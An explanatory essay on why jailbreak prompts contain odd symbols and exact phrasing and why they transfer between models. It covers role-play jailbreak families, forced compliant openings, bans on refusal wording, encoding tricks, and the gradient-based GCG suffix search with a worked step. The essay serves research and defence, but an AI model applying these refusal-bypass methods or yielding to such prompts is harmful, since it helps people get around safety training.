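# Why jailbreak prompts contain strange symbols and exact phrasing, and why they work on more than one model

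## What does a language model receive when someone sends it a jailbreak prompt?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak prompt gets the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. By 2023 people had published many jailbreak prompts, and researchers had begun to write programs that search for them. Many of these prompts contain stray symbols, broken words, scraps of code or wording that seems arbitrary. A small edit can stop one from working, yet the unedited prompt sometimes works on a model from a different company. The explanation for both starts with the model's input, which differs from what the person typed.

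### From typed text to tokens

When someone sends a message such as "What does a heart doctor do?", a separate program called a tokenizer first splits it into units of text called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, and most models receive these numbers instead of the letters. The model uses each number to look up a row of values, which it then uses in its calculations.

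The vocabulary comes from a sample of text. One common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares most tokenizers to compression programs, because they give a common word its own token and split a rare one into several. The paper's own comparison covers fourteen tokenizers, with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to over 256,000.

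GPT-4o's tokenizer treats "doctor" as a single token. It splits the typo "doctro" into two, "doct" and "ro", while the tokenizer for Meta's Llama 3.2 models splits it into three, "do", "ct" and "ro". A single typo therefore gives the model a sequence of a different length, made of pieces that may have little to do with medicine, and the sequence depends on the tokenizer. Even a correctly spelled word can produce different tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes how GPT-4's tokens for "strawberry" change with capital letters, a leading space or a neighbouring symbol, and counts 22 distinct tokens across a handful of variants.

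Models can often still interpret oddly spelled text correctly. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues asked models to name words from their dictionary definitions, using only definitions each model had already answered correctly. They then inserted one random character into an important word in each definition, turning "young" (one token) into something like "youneg" (two tokens, "you" and "neg"). The smallest version of Google's Gemma 2 still got 86% right, and the largest got 95%. An odd spelling can therefore change the input substantially while leaving the request intelligible. The effect depends on the kind of change, though. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced plain letters with decorative Unicode look-alikes, accuracy fell by about half on average.

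### The markers around the message

Before the model receives the message, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show who is speaking and where the model's reply begins. For the question about heart doctors, the full input might be a marker for the operator's instructions, a line asking for helpful answers, a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a final marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the guide to this step in a widely used software library, explains that the result is still one sequence of tokens for the model to continue. Without the final marker, some models continue the user's message instead of answering it. Markers also differ between models, even between two chat models built on the same base, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes the answers drastically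 worse.

Modern templates separate messages with special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that only the template can insert. If a user types the characters of one of these tokens, the tokenizer encodes them as several ordinary text tokens, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026). The model therefore receives a different input, even though the typed version looks identical on a screen.

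Developers put their conversational training examples into this format, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), modern models follow it very consistently. Models also learn to refuse from examples in this format.

### A reply is a series of predictions

Given the whole sequence, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After the heart-doctor question, "A" might get a high probability, since many good answers begin "A cardiologist", and "Banana" next to none. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until a token comes up that means stop. For a reply made of tokens y₁ to y_H, the probability of the whole is a product:

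P(reply | input) = P(y₁ | input) × P(y₂ | input, y₁) × … × P(y_H | input, y₁, …, y_H₋₁)

The probability of each token depends on everything before it, so the opening of a reply strongly influences the rest. The software also picks each token partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token.

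A language model produces a refusal through the same calculation as any other reply. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) describes safety training as some combination of fine-tuning on example replies and preference optimization, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Both methods make refusals probable after harmful requests. This tendency has a measurable counterpart inside the model, which researchers call the refusal direction. But the training only adjusts the model's predictions, which still depend on the input, and whoever writes the prompt controls much of that input.

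Alignment training seems to leave most of what a model learned earlier intact. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of alignment as an after-the-fact repair of models that can already produce harmful content. Jailbreaks support this view because a short run of punctuation and word fragments contains no technical knowledge. If a model gives a correct and detailed answer after reading one, the detail must have come from the model.

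A recent experiment shows how far a refusal is a matter of probability. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, took 50 harmful requests and put them, unaltered, to Llama 2-7B, a small Meta model from 2023. Asked once, the model gave no successful answer to any of them. They then asked each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. By their strictest automatic check, half of the requests now had at least one harmful answer, and a rough reading by hand put the share at 42%. Nobody had added a symbol or changed a word. The arithmetic behind this is familiar from dice. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

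1 − (1 − p)^K

and with p at 1%, ninety tries bring it to about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues are careful about the inference. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text, and the result concerns the model's behaviour, which is not direct evidence about what remains in its parameters. Still, a single refusal tells one less than it appears to.

### Prompts from people and strings from search

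The odd text in jailbreak prompts has two main origins. Public jailbreaks are written and shared by people. They tend to be readable, often built around a role-play or an invented persona, with unusual symbols or spellings mixed in. Adversarial suffixes are found by programs that search for a short string which, added after a request, makes the model likely to begin a compliant reply. The basic search doesn't require the string to make sense. Most of this research builds on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method introduced by Zou and colleagues. Automatic methods can also produce fluent prose, since some use a language model to rephrase a request repeatedly.

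GCG and manual trial and error also require different access to the model. GCG requires white-box access, which means having the model's parameters and being able to calculate how a change in the input would alter the probability of a given reply. In practice, this requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its parameters for download. A person composing a prompt by trial and error needs only black-box access, which means being able to send text and read the replies. If a string made on an open-weight model also works on a closed one, the attacker doesn't need the closed model's parameters, which is why so much research concerns strings that work on more than one model.

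Such a string can work on most requests to one model and still fail on another. Universality is the success of one string on many different requests to the same model. Transfer is success on a model other than the one the string was made for; the literature calls the first model the source and the other the target. In 2023 Zou and colleagues optimized a single suffix on Llama-2-7B-Chat over 25 harmful requests. It worked on 88% of those requests and on 84% of 100 others not used in the search, which is strong universality. To test transfer, they tried suffixes made on Vicuna, an open-weight model, on commercial systems. The better of two suffixes succeeded on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 1.8% for the requests alone, but on none of the requests to Claude 2.

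The same experiments produced a much higher figure for GPT-3.5, 86.6%. A request counted as a success if any one of several suffixes worked on it, so this is not the success rate of a single suffix.

### What a success rate counts

All these percentages are attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the model gives a harmful answer, as decided by a stated judge. If a study allows up to K responses per request, the usual formula is

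attack success rate = (requests with at least one response that the judge passes) ÷ (all requests)

The rate is measured per request, so it can rise with the number of tries, K, even when the attack is no better on any single try. Angell and colleagues sample ten responses to each prompt and separately report the average score, which they call the jailbreak's strength, and the highest score, which they call its success.

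The judge makes at least as much difference. The cheapest kind looks for refusal phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), for example, a reply counts as a jailbreak if it contains none of 30 listed phrases, is at least ten characters long and does not begin with an error or block message from the provider. This check is free and instantaneous and always gives the same verdict for the same reply, which is convenient when there are about 215,000 replies. However, it does not test whether the reply answers the question. The next cheapest kind is a classifier, a model that learns from human judgments and gives each reply a risk score.

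A third approach scores usefulness. StrongREJECT, the best-known rubric of this type, has a language model decide whether the reply refuses (r = 1 if so, otherwise 0) and rate how specific (s) and how convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

so a refusal gets zero, and so does a compliant reply that is as vague and unconvincing as possible. Nguyen and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

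They applied all three approaches to eight attacks on three small open-weight models. On Vicuna, GCG scored 90% when judged by refusal phrases, 36% by the classifier and 34% by the rubric. The figures below pool the three models, with 150 cases for each attack.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Usefulness rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
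| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation goes from first place to last, depending on the measure. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 only turned the request back into English. Those replies contain no refusal, but they help nobody. The story and the suffix tie on the first measure, and each beats the other on one of the remaining two. The judges therefore measure somewhat different things, rather than differing only in strictness. The study is small and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full run, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the gaps.

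Early jailbreak studies often judged success by checking replies for refusal phrases, so a high success rate from that period may mean little more than that the model did not decline. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a dataset of 330 replies from GPT-4o mini to various jailbreak prompts. None of the replies was an explicit refusal, but human annotators had marked only 73 of them (22%) as successful jailbreaks.

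A rubric's accuracy depends on the model that applies it. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) reports that a small judge, Gemma-2-9B, marked about 30% of word-for-word refusals as not refused. When one reply plainly declined to write a sexist email, the judge recorded no refusal and gave it 5 for convincingness and 4 for specificity, so the formula returned 0.875, a clear success. Other judges are more accurate. On 400 replies with human labels, Mu found that StrongREJECT with a larger judge model agreed with people 89.5% of the time. The best of the six judges he tested, JADES, which splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers separately, reached 92.3%. It still counted 5.8% of the replies that people had marked as failures as successes, which raises the reported success rate.

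## What do the odd symbols in hand-written public jailbreaks do?

A typical public jailbreak describes a character who ignores all rules, tells the model to play that character, and repeats the instruction several times. Some also contain rows of repeated symbols, labels in square brackets, the exact words the reply must start with, or digits in place of letters.

There are four likely explanations for these features. Rows of symbols and bracketed labels resemble the markers of a chat template, so a model may treat part of the user's text as structure. Telling the model how to begin its reply can make a refusal unlikely to follow. Altered spelling may be readable to the model but unlike the examples that taught it to refuse. Some oddities may do nothing, and survive because people copy whatever was in a version that worked. All four could apply to the same prompt. The evidence is stronger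 for some explanations than for others, and very little of it concerns symbols directly.

### What people shared

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. They drew on 14 sources, made up of Reddit forums, Discord servers, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. They identified jailbreaks mainly by the tags users had given their own posts, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 1,405 jailbreak prompts, about 9% of the total. Three people independently checked a sample of 400 prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

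Most of the people who wrote these jailbreaks seem to have been amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. The prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. Most were close in meaning to harmless role-playing game prompts, which also ask a model to stay in character.

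Many of the prompts were near-copies of each other. Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and sorted the collection into 131 families. Eleven families had nine or more members. The methods in these eleven included an invented persona, a claim that the model was running in a special developer mode, an order to ignore earlier instructions, and a fictional world with its own rules.

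The team then tested five prompts from each of the eleven large families on 390 questions, asking each question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the questions alone had an attack success rate of 41%. This rate is high because the questions included requests for legal and financial advice, which the model often answered without a jailbreak. Adding a jailbreak raised the average to 68.5%, and the best prompt reached 99.8%. The rate rose from 5% to 52% for questions about illegal activity but fell from 97% to 90% for political lobbying. Some of the material in a jailbreak can work against its purpose. In one case the model refused to write campaign emails because the task did not suit the character it was playing.

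This collection is the best record of what people shared in that first year, but it offers little evidence about symbols because Shen and colleagues removed the punctuation before measuring which phrases recurred within a family.

### Dividers and bracketed labels

In a well-known example from May 2024, an author who posts as Pliny the Prompter published a prompt that got past GPT-4o's refusals hours after the model's release. OpenAI later blocked the prompt. VentureBeat, which interviewed him, described its "seemingly arbitrary symbols and highly specific phrasing". The prompt included a row of repeated symbols and a label like one a program might attach to a user's question, which resemble the formatting in a chat template.

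It is less clear that the resemblance to special tokens affects the model. A typed imitation of a special token reaches the model as ordinary text, so it can work only if the model has learned to treat similar-looking text as a boundary. That is plausible because models learn from large amounts of code and formatted documents, where rows of symbols and short labels often separate sections.

Some indirect evidence supports the idea. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, found that altering the template itself made harmful answers more likely on all eight models they tested, so refusal depends partly on the real markers. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that even one stray character can disrupt refusal in most of the eight open models tested, and connects this with how rarely such characters appear as separate tokens in training text. Neither result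 shows that a row of symbols typed inside a user's message has the same effect.

Strings found by search are a closer parallel. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Stein and colleagues (2024) used GCG to attack a small Llama 2 chat model. In some attacks they restricted the search to non-letter characters, and it still found strings that produced compliant replies. Symbols alone can therefore change whether a model refuses, at least when a program with access to the model's parameters chooses them.

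The same experiments also produced what the researchers call role hacking, in which the model loses track of who wrote what. After giving a harmful reply, the model sometimes objected to it as though the user had written it. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* lists this among the behaviours that the search found and the researchers had not seen before. The template explanation predicts this kind of confusion. But the search tried thousands of alternatives, and a person who simply types a row of equals signs may not get the same result.

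Pliny gives a different explanation. The show notes for his interview with Latent Space, a podcast about AI engineering, mention his dividers alongside what he calls "steered chaos", which is supposed to pull a model "out-of-distribution", away from the kinds of text it was trained on. The notes also describe jailbreaking as "99% intuition" and as a matter of bonding with the model. This is a practitioner's account, and he may be right that the dividers help but wrong about why. Intuition is a poor guide to which part of a long prompt makes it work.

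### Orders about the opening of the reply

Bracketed labels may also work more simply, by becoming part of the model's reply. The best-known public jailbreak, which gave Shen and colleagues' study its title, tells the model to begin its answers with the character's name in square brackets. Once written, the label affects which words are likely to come next.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argue in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks can work by exploiting what they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the model can't refuse without disobeying a harmless instruction or writing something very improbable.

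Some jailbreak prompts tell the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. This instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the agreement. In the model's training text, a refusal seldom follows an enthusiastic yes, so the most probable continuation is an answer. Forbidding apologies, disclaimers and words common in refusals has a similar effect. It makes the usual first tokens of a refusal less likely, and once the model has begun an answer, it tends to continue.

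Wei and colleagues tested both devices against matched controls. They gave GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models, then labelled the replies by hand. One control prompt asked the model to open with a plain greeting. Another reversed the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers.

| Version of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
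| Unaltered | 3% | 0% |
| Must open with a plain greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Must open with enthusiastic agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Rules that encourage refusal wording | 0% | 0% |
| Rules that forbid refusal wording | 25% | 16% |
| Letters replaced by look-alike digits and symbols | 9% | 0% |

The controls make this stronger evidence than a success rate alone. Ordering the model to open with a greeting barely changed the result, so the content of the order mattered. The samples are small, however, and luck could explain part of the gap between enthusiastic agreement and a greeting, which was seven requests against two. The gap for the rules about wording, eight against none, is harder to attribute to luck.

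A second experiment removed such orders from a prompt that people were already sharing. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 public jailbreaks and tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When they deleted the sentences telling the model never to refuse from the most effective jailbreak, the share of replies that were not refusals fell by almost half. Deleting the words that stressed the character's immorality lowered it by a similar amount. Replacing these passages with short ones preserved more of the effect than deleting them. These results fit the competing objectives explanation, but they come from one prompt and only from requests for misinformation.

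Explicit orders about the reply therefore have the best support of the four explanations. They may also explain some features that look arbitrary. Banning a list of common words, or demanding a particular label, makes certain replies less likely.

### Spellings that safety training may not cover

In the table above, replacing letters with look-alike digits and symbols raised GPT-4's rate from one request in 32 to three in 32. Wei and colleagues attribute such cases to mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from an enormous and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller and narrower one. As a result, it can understand some requests in forms it has not learned to refuse.

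Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, is a more extreme example than altered spelling. When Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64 and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests. The older and less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, and 91% of its replies were unclear or off the subject, because it could not follow the encoding well enough to be misled by it. The account predicts this, since a gap between what a model can read and what it will refuse can exist only if the model can read the text.

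The account is hard to test more directly. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' training data or parameters, and they acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Without the data, one can attribute almost any unusual prompt that works to a gap in safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two ideas as the prominent hypothesis, but describes the exact reasons for failure as "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that prompts combining techniques a model can resist separately provide new support for mismatched generalization.

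Odd spelling can also defeat a check that looks for familiar prompts. Shen and colleagues saw signs of such a check when they repeated their tests on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main jailbreak families had fallen from 68.5% to 10.3%. The model even refused to add one and one when the question came with an old jailbreak, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the request. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

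They then added random typos to the prompts, which raised the average success rate to between 27% and 39%, depending on how many words they changed. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back raised it to 34%, and having a language model reword them raised it to between 36% and 38%. Typos therefore had no special effect. Any change that made the text less like the known versions helped, which suggests that the safeguard was tied to particular wording.

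This is good evidence that spelling can affect whether a safeguard detects a prompt. It does not show why public jailbreaks contain odd spellings, since Shen and colleagues added the typos themselves. Models read misspelled words well but decorative Unicode characters much less well, so a prompt that avoids a refusal by using them may get a worse answer.

### Claimed and measured success

That drawback helps to explain why many publicized jailbreaks work less well than reported. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) re-examines an earlier paper that reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. The earlier paper printed the start of a reply that appeared to contain instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment and read the full replies, they found nothing usable about explosives, and most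 of the text was empty or incoherent.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, using 313 harmful requests. Only two averaged above 0.5 out of 1 on GPT-4o under the paper's own StrongREJECT rubric. Scores were usually far below the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the methods. The most effective jailbreaks used a second language model to rewrite each request in fluent prose, so a jailbreak didn't need strange text to succeed.

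Part of the discrepancy came from how replies were judged. Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 replies and compared their ratings with those of automatic methods. A search for refusal phrases overestimated success by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rest of the discrepancy came from the jailbreaks themselves, which tended to make models less capable.

To show this, Souly and colleagues had to separate a model's ability to answer from its willingness. They gave the same prompts to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any change in its score had to come from the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that most reduced refusals in ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers from Dolphin. The team then tested GPT-4o by applying the jailbreaks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard exam for language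 models, and found the same pattern.

Jailbreaks can still be harmful. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged a score of at least 0.95 on all three models. But someone who gets a useless reply may think the prompt worked because the model didn't refuse, and post it for others to copy.

### Parts that survive by copying

Jailbreak prompts were easy to copy, and people often did. Fortune (2023) described Jailbreak Chat, a website where Alex Albert collected prompts from Reddit and other forums alongside his own. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Shen and colleagues found that prompts from the larger families typically appeared on seven of their sources over 208 days and changed during that time, compared with two sources over 42 days for small families.

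Votes are weak evidence that a whole prompt works, and they don't show what each part does. In April 2023 Wei and colleagues took four of the most highly rated prompts from Albert's site. Three of them succeeded on between 50% and 75% of the requests to GPT-4. The fourth failed on every request to both GPT-4 and Claude. Its high rating may have come from its use on GPT-3.5, where role-play prompts worked much better.

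Chance makes it even harder for an author to judge a single symbol. Suppose a prompt works on 30% of tries. Its author gets a refusal, adds a row of asterisks and tries again. Even if the asterisks do nothing, the second try has a 30% chance of succeeding, and they will then appear to have helped. If it succeeds, the author posts the new version. Other people have little reason to remove anything from a prompt that works, especially if each test takes several tries and a careful reading of the replies.

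Prompts that grow in this way should contain parts that contribute nothing. When Yu and colleagues gave the AI character in their most effective prompt an ordinary name, the success rate hardly changed. They also noticed that many public variants differed only in this name and performed about equally well. Renaming the user's character, originally Niccolò Machiavelli, mattered slightly more, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the original name suggested indifference to morality. A detail that looks decorative can therefore carry meaning, so reading a prompt is not enough to identify its useless parts.

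*The Tower of Babel Revisited* (2025) tested its own jailbreak by removing four components one at a time. Success generally fell without the fictional setting and character, and removing a "sandwich" structure made only a modest difference. Removing a component the researchers call the guide word raised success on GPT-4o by about 17 percentage points in Chinese and 3 in English, so they had unknowingly included a part that made their prompt less effective on that model.

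Such experiments are uncommon, although the method is simple. *JailbreakLens* (2024) presents a tool that divides a prompt into components and creates variations so that an analyst can compare their effects. Its components are sentences or groups of sentences, which suits the study of strategy but is too coarse to test a divider or a pair of brackets.

A jailbreak prompt's length correlates only weakly with its success. Yu and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.2 across their collection, and Shen and colleagues found one of 0.16 among 55 prompts, which is too small to distinguish from chance. We would expect weak correlations if many additions were useless, but they prove little, because long and short prompts also differ in other ways.

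The copying explanation is plausible for symbols but has hardly been tested. Yu and colleagues studied only prompts that were smoothly worded, logical and free of what they called "odd irregularities". That was reasonable for a study of how people persuade a model in ordinary language, but it excluded the symbols discussed here. Their results show that public jailbreaks can retain words that have no effect, but we can only guess whether the same is true of the asterisks and brackets around those words.

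## How does an automatic search arrive at a string no person would write?

People who write public jailbreaks have to guess which parts of a prompt matter, while GCG calculates this from the model's parameters. It can start with a row of exclamation marks, replace one token at a time, and keep the changes that make a chosen reply more probable. Researchers had developed most of its parts by 2020 for purposes unrelated to refusal.

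### From single letters to whole strings

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used a program to look for misprints that would fool a classifier, which read news stories letter by letter and sorted them into four subjects. One story reported that the South African township of Soweto was marking its 100th birthday in a mood of optimism, and the classifier labelled it world news with 57% confidence. When the program changed the last letter of "mood" to a capital P, the classifier labelled the story science and technology with 95% confidence.

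One could find such a change by trying every letter in every position and running the model each time. HotFlip avoided most of this work by using the gradient, a list of slopes showing how the model's error would change if each number in its input changed slightly. It used the gradient to choose changes to the text, much as developers use gradients to adjust a model's parameters during training. One calculation estimated the effect of every possible swap. By combining several swaps, the program could make the classifier misclassify more than 90% of the stories with high confidence.

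The altered text had to keep its meaning, because a classifier that changes its answer when the meaning changes has not made a mistake. This was easy with misprints, and people sorted the altered stories almost as accurately as the originals. Replacing whole words without changing the meaning was much harder. In film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word to be replaced only by one with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They found only 41 altered reviews that the model misclassified, 2% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly.

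Two years later, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a few words that they could add to the front of any review, without changing the review itself, to make the model misjudge it. Their program started with the word "the" repeated, then replaced words to make the wrong answer more likely across a batch of reviews. They barred words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would trivially change the answer. The search found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding these three words reduced the model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

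Wallace and colleagues also applied the search to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that writes text instead of choosing a label. They found a string that led it to produce racist text even when the user's own words had nothing to do with race.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) put the next version of the search to constructive use, testing what language models had already learned, for example whether they could tell a good review from a bad one. The researchers gave a model a review followed by a blank and looked at which words the model rated as likely to fill it. The result depended on the wording around the blank, so they had a program choose the wording. A model called RoBERTa classified 85.2% of reviews correctly with "this movie was" before the blank, and 91.4% with the program's choice, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

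The task was harmless and the model had no refusals to overcome, yet the best string was as odd as many adversarial suffixes. So at least some of the oddness comes from the search itself, whatever its goal.

AutoPrompt used the gradient only to estimate which token swaps were worth testing. It then ran the model on each candidate and kept the best. GCG later adopted this two-step method.

Even so, earlier automatic searches against chat models trained to refuse had mostly failed. Zou and colleagues suggest that researchers were still thinking about classifiers, where the main difficulty was preserving the meaning of the text, and where fooling a model with gibberish proved little. But a jailbreak can add any string, because a model should refuse a harmful request whatever text follows it. They also suggest that harmful answers weren't worth extracting until models were capable enough to give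 useful ones.

### The opening as a target

A search needs a goal that a program can calculate. "Get a harmful answer" is not one, because someone or something would have to judge every reply. Zou and colleagues instead chose an opening phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it. For a harmless request for a bread recipe, the phrase might be "Sure, here is a recipe for bread". GCG looks for the string that minimizes

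loss = −log P(opening phrase | request and string)

where P is the probability that the model's reply begins with exactly that phrase. The logarithm is the natural one, so a phrase that is certain to appear has a loss of 0, one with a 50% chance has a loss of about 0.7, and one with a 5% chance has a loss of about 3. To find a single string for many requests, the program adds up the losses for all of them.

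The program aims for an agreeing opening because it is short, easy to adapt to each request, and leaves the model to write the rest. A complete harmful answer would fit only one request, and the model may be very unlikely to produce it word for word, since there are usually many ways to answer.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models with versions of the same models from before safety training. Their predictions differed most in the first few tokens of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

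They then tested how much depends on those words. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they made safety-trained models begin with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write examples of good replies have little reason to write one that starts to comply and then refuses, so the model is rarely trained to switch to a refusal. They showed that adding such examples to training made models more resistant, which is good evidence for their explanation of why the opening matters.

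Targeting only the first token would not be specific enough. Zou and colleagues point out that a string telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke would also make "Sure" a likely first word. To keep the reply on the subject, they had the target phrase repeat the request.

This doesn't always work. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a search for one suffix that would work on many requests, run separately on two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models agreed to help, then wrote about unrelated subjects such as fitness tips and Marvel characters. Their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.05 and 0.03 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for the same attack on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A low loss therefore means only that the model is likely to begin its response in the chosen way, so researchers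 still have to check the rest.

### One step of the search

Suppose someone asks a model what colour to paint a door, and the goal is a reply that begins with "Blue". The numbers in this example are invented. The string after the question is five exclamation marks, each a separate token. The probability of "Blue" is about 5%, so the loss is 3.0.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about half a million ways to replace one of the five marks. Running the model on every one would take too long, so the program first uses the gradient to estimate which swaps would help. Replacing a token changes the row of numbers that the model looks up for it. The program multiplies each change by the corresponding slope and adds up the results:

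estimated change in loss = (new token's numbers − old token's numbers) · gradient

The estimate is cheap but unreliable. A slope describes the effect of a very small change, and replacing one token with another is a large one. A hillside may rise steeply under a walker's feet and fall away a few metres ahead. The program therefore uses the estimates only to choose candidates, then puts each candidate into the string and runs the model to get the true loss. Suppose it tests three:

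| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | True loss | True probability of "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mark becomes "sea" | −1.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| Third mark becomes "tile" | −0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 20% |
| Fourth mark becomes "Monday" | −0.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 9% |

"Sea" has the best estimate, but it hardly helps. The program keeps "tile", which raises the probability of "Blue" from about 5% to about 20%. The string now has "tile" between two pairs of exclamation marks. The effect of every other swap may have changed, so the program calculates a new gradient and repeats the process.

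HotFlip relied on its estimates and would have chosen "sea". AutoPrompt would have checked its candidates, but it chose one position before each step and considered swaps only there. If it had chosen the first position, it would not have tried "tile" in that step. GCG draws its candidates from all positions, a difference from AutoPrompt that Zou and colleagues call "seemingly minor".

The name Greedy Coordinate Gradient describes the procedure. A coordinate is one position in the string. A greedy search takes the best next step it can find, so it may miss a better string that it could reach only by passing through a worse one.

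### Why the result looks arbitrary

The loss does not reward readable text. If a sentence about the sea and a jumble of tokens make "Blue" equally likely, they have the same loss, so the program does not favor the sentence. There are also far more jumbles than sentences, so a search that ignores readability will nearly always end on a jumble.

A nonsensical string can even make a passage more probable to a model than the text that originally came before it. *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025) includes examples in which GCG searched for text to put before a harmless piece of a story. In one of them, a frightened boy hopes that someone would "help him", and then hears a voice. The loss for this passage, which is lower when the model assigns it a higher probability, was 11.55 after the original sentences and 10.11 after a string of nonsense that included the words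 "asked cake". In another example, the loss fell from 17.22 to 12.99.

The nonsense before "help him" still ended in "would", like the original, which makes sense because "would" leads naturally into "help him". A search can keep or find a sensible word if that word lowers the loss, even if the words around it are nonsense.

Changing one token at a time also makes the string more disordered. A person can write a whole phrase at once, but the program would have to build it token by token, and each token would have to score better than the other candidates before the rest of the phrase was there to give it meaning. Part of a phrase is often no use, so the search is likely to choose other tokens.

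The final string also depends on the order of the changes. In the toy example, the search chose "tile" when all its neighbours were exclamation marks. Later steps may replace those neighbours, and "tile" may stay even if it no longer helps much. An exclamation mark also stays if the search never finds a better token for its position. The final string is therefore a mixture of tokens that matter, tokens that mattered earlier and leftovers from the starting text, and a reader can't easily tell them apart.

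Finally, many different strings can achieve the same goal. GCG tests a random selection of the promising swaps, so two searches from the same starting text can soon diverge. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each suffix was designed for a single harmful request, though most also worked on at least some others. Their strength varied widely.

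Because so many strings work, a particular token may be there only because the program happened to test it at the right moment. Some finished strings contain readable fragments that resemble instructions, but the search had no rule favouring readable text.

### How well the search works

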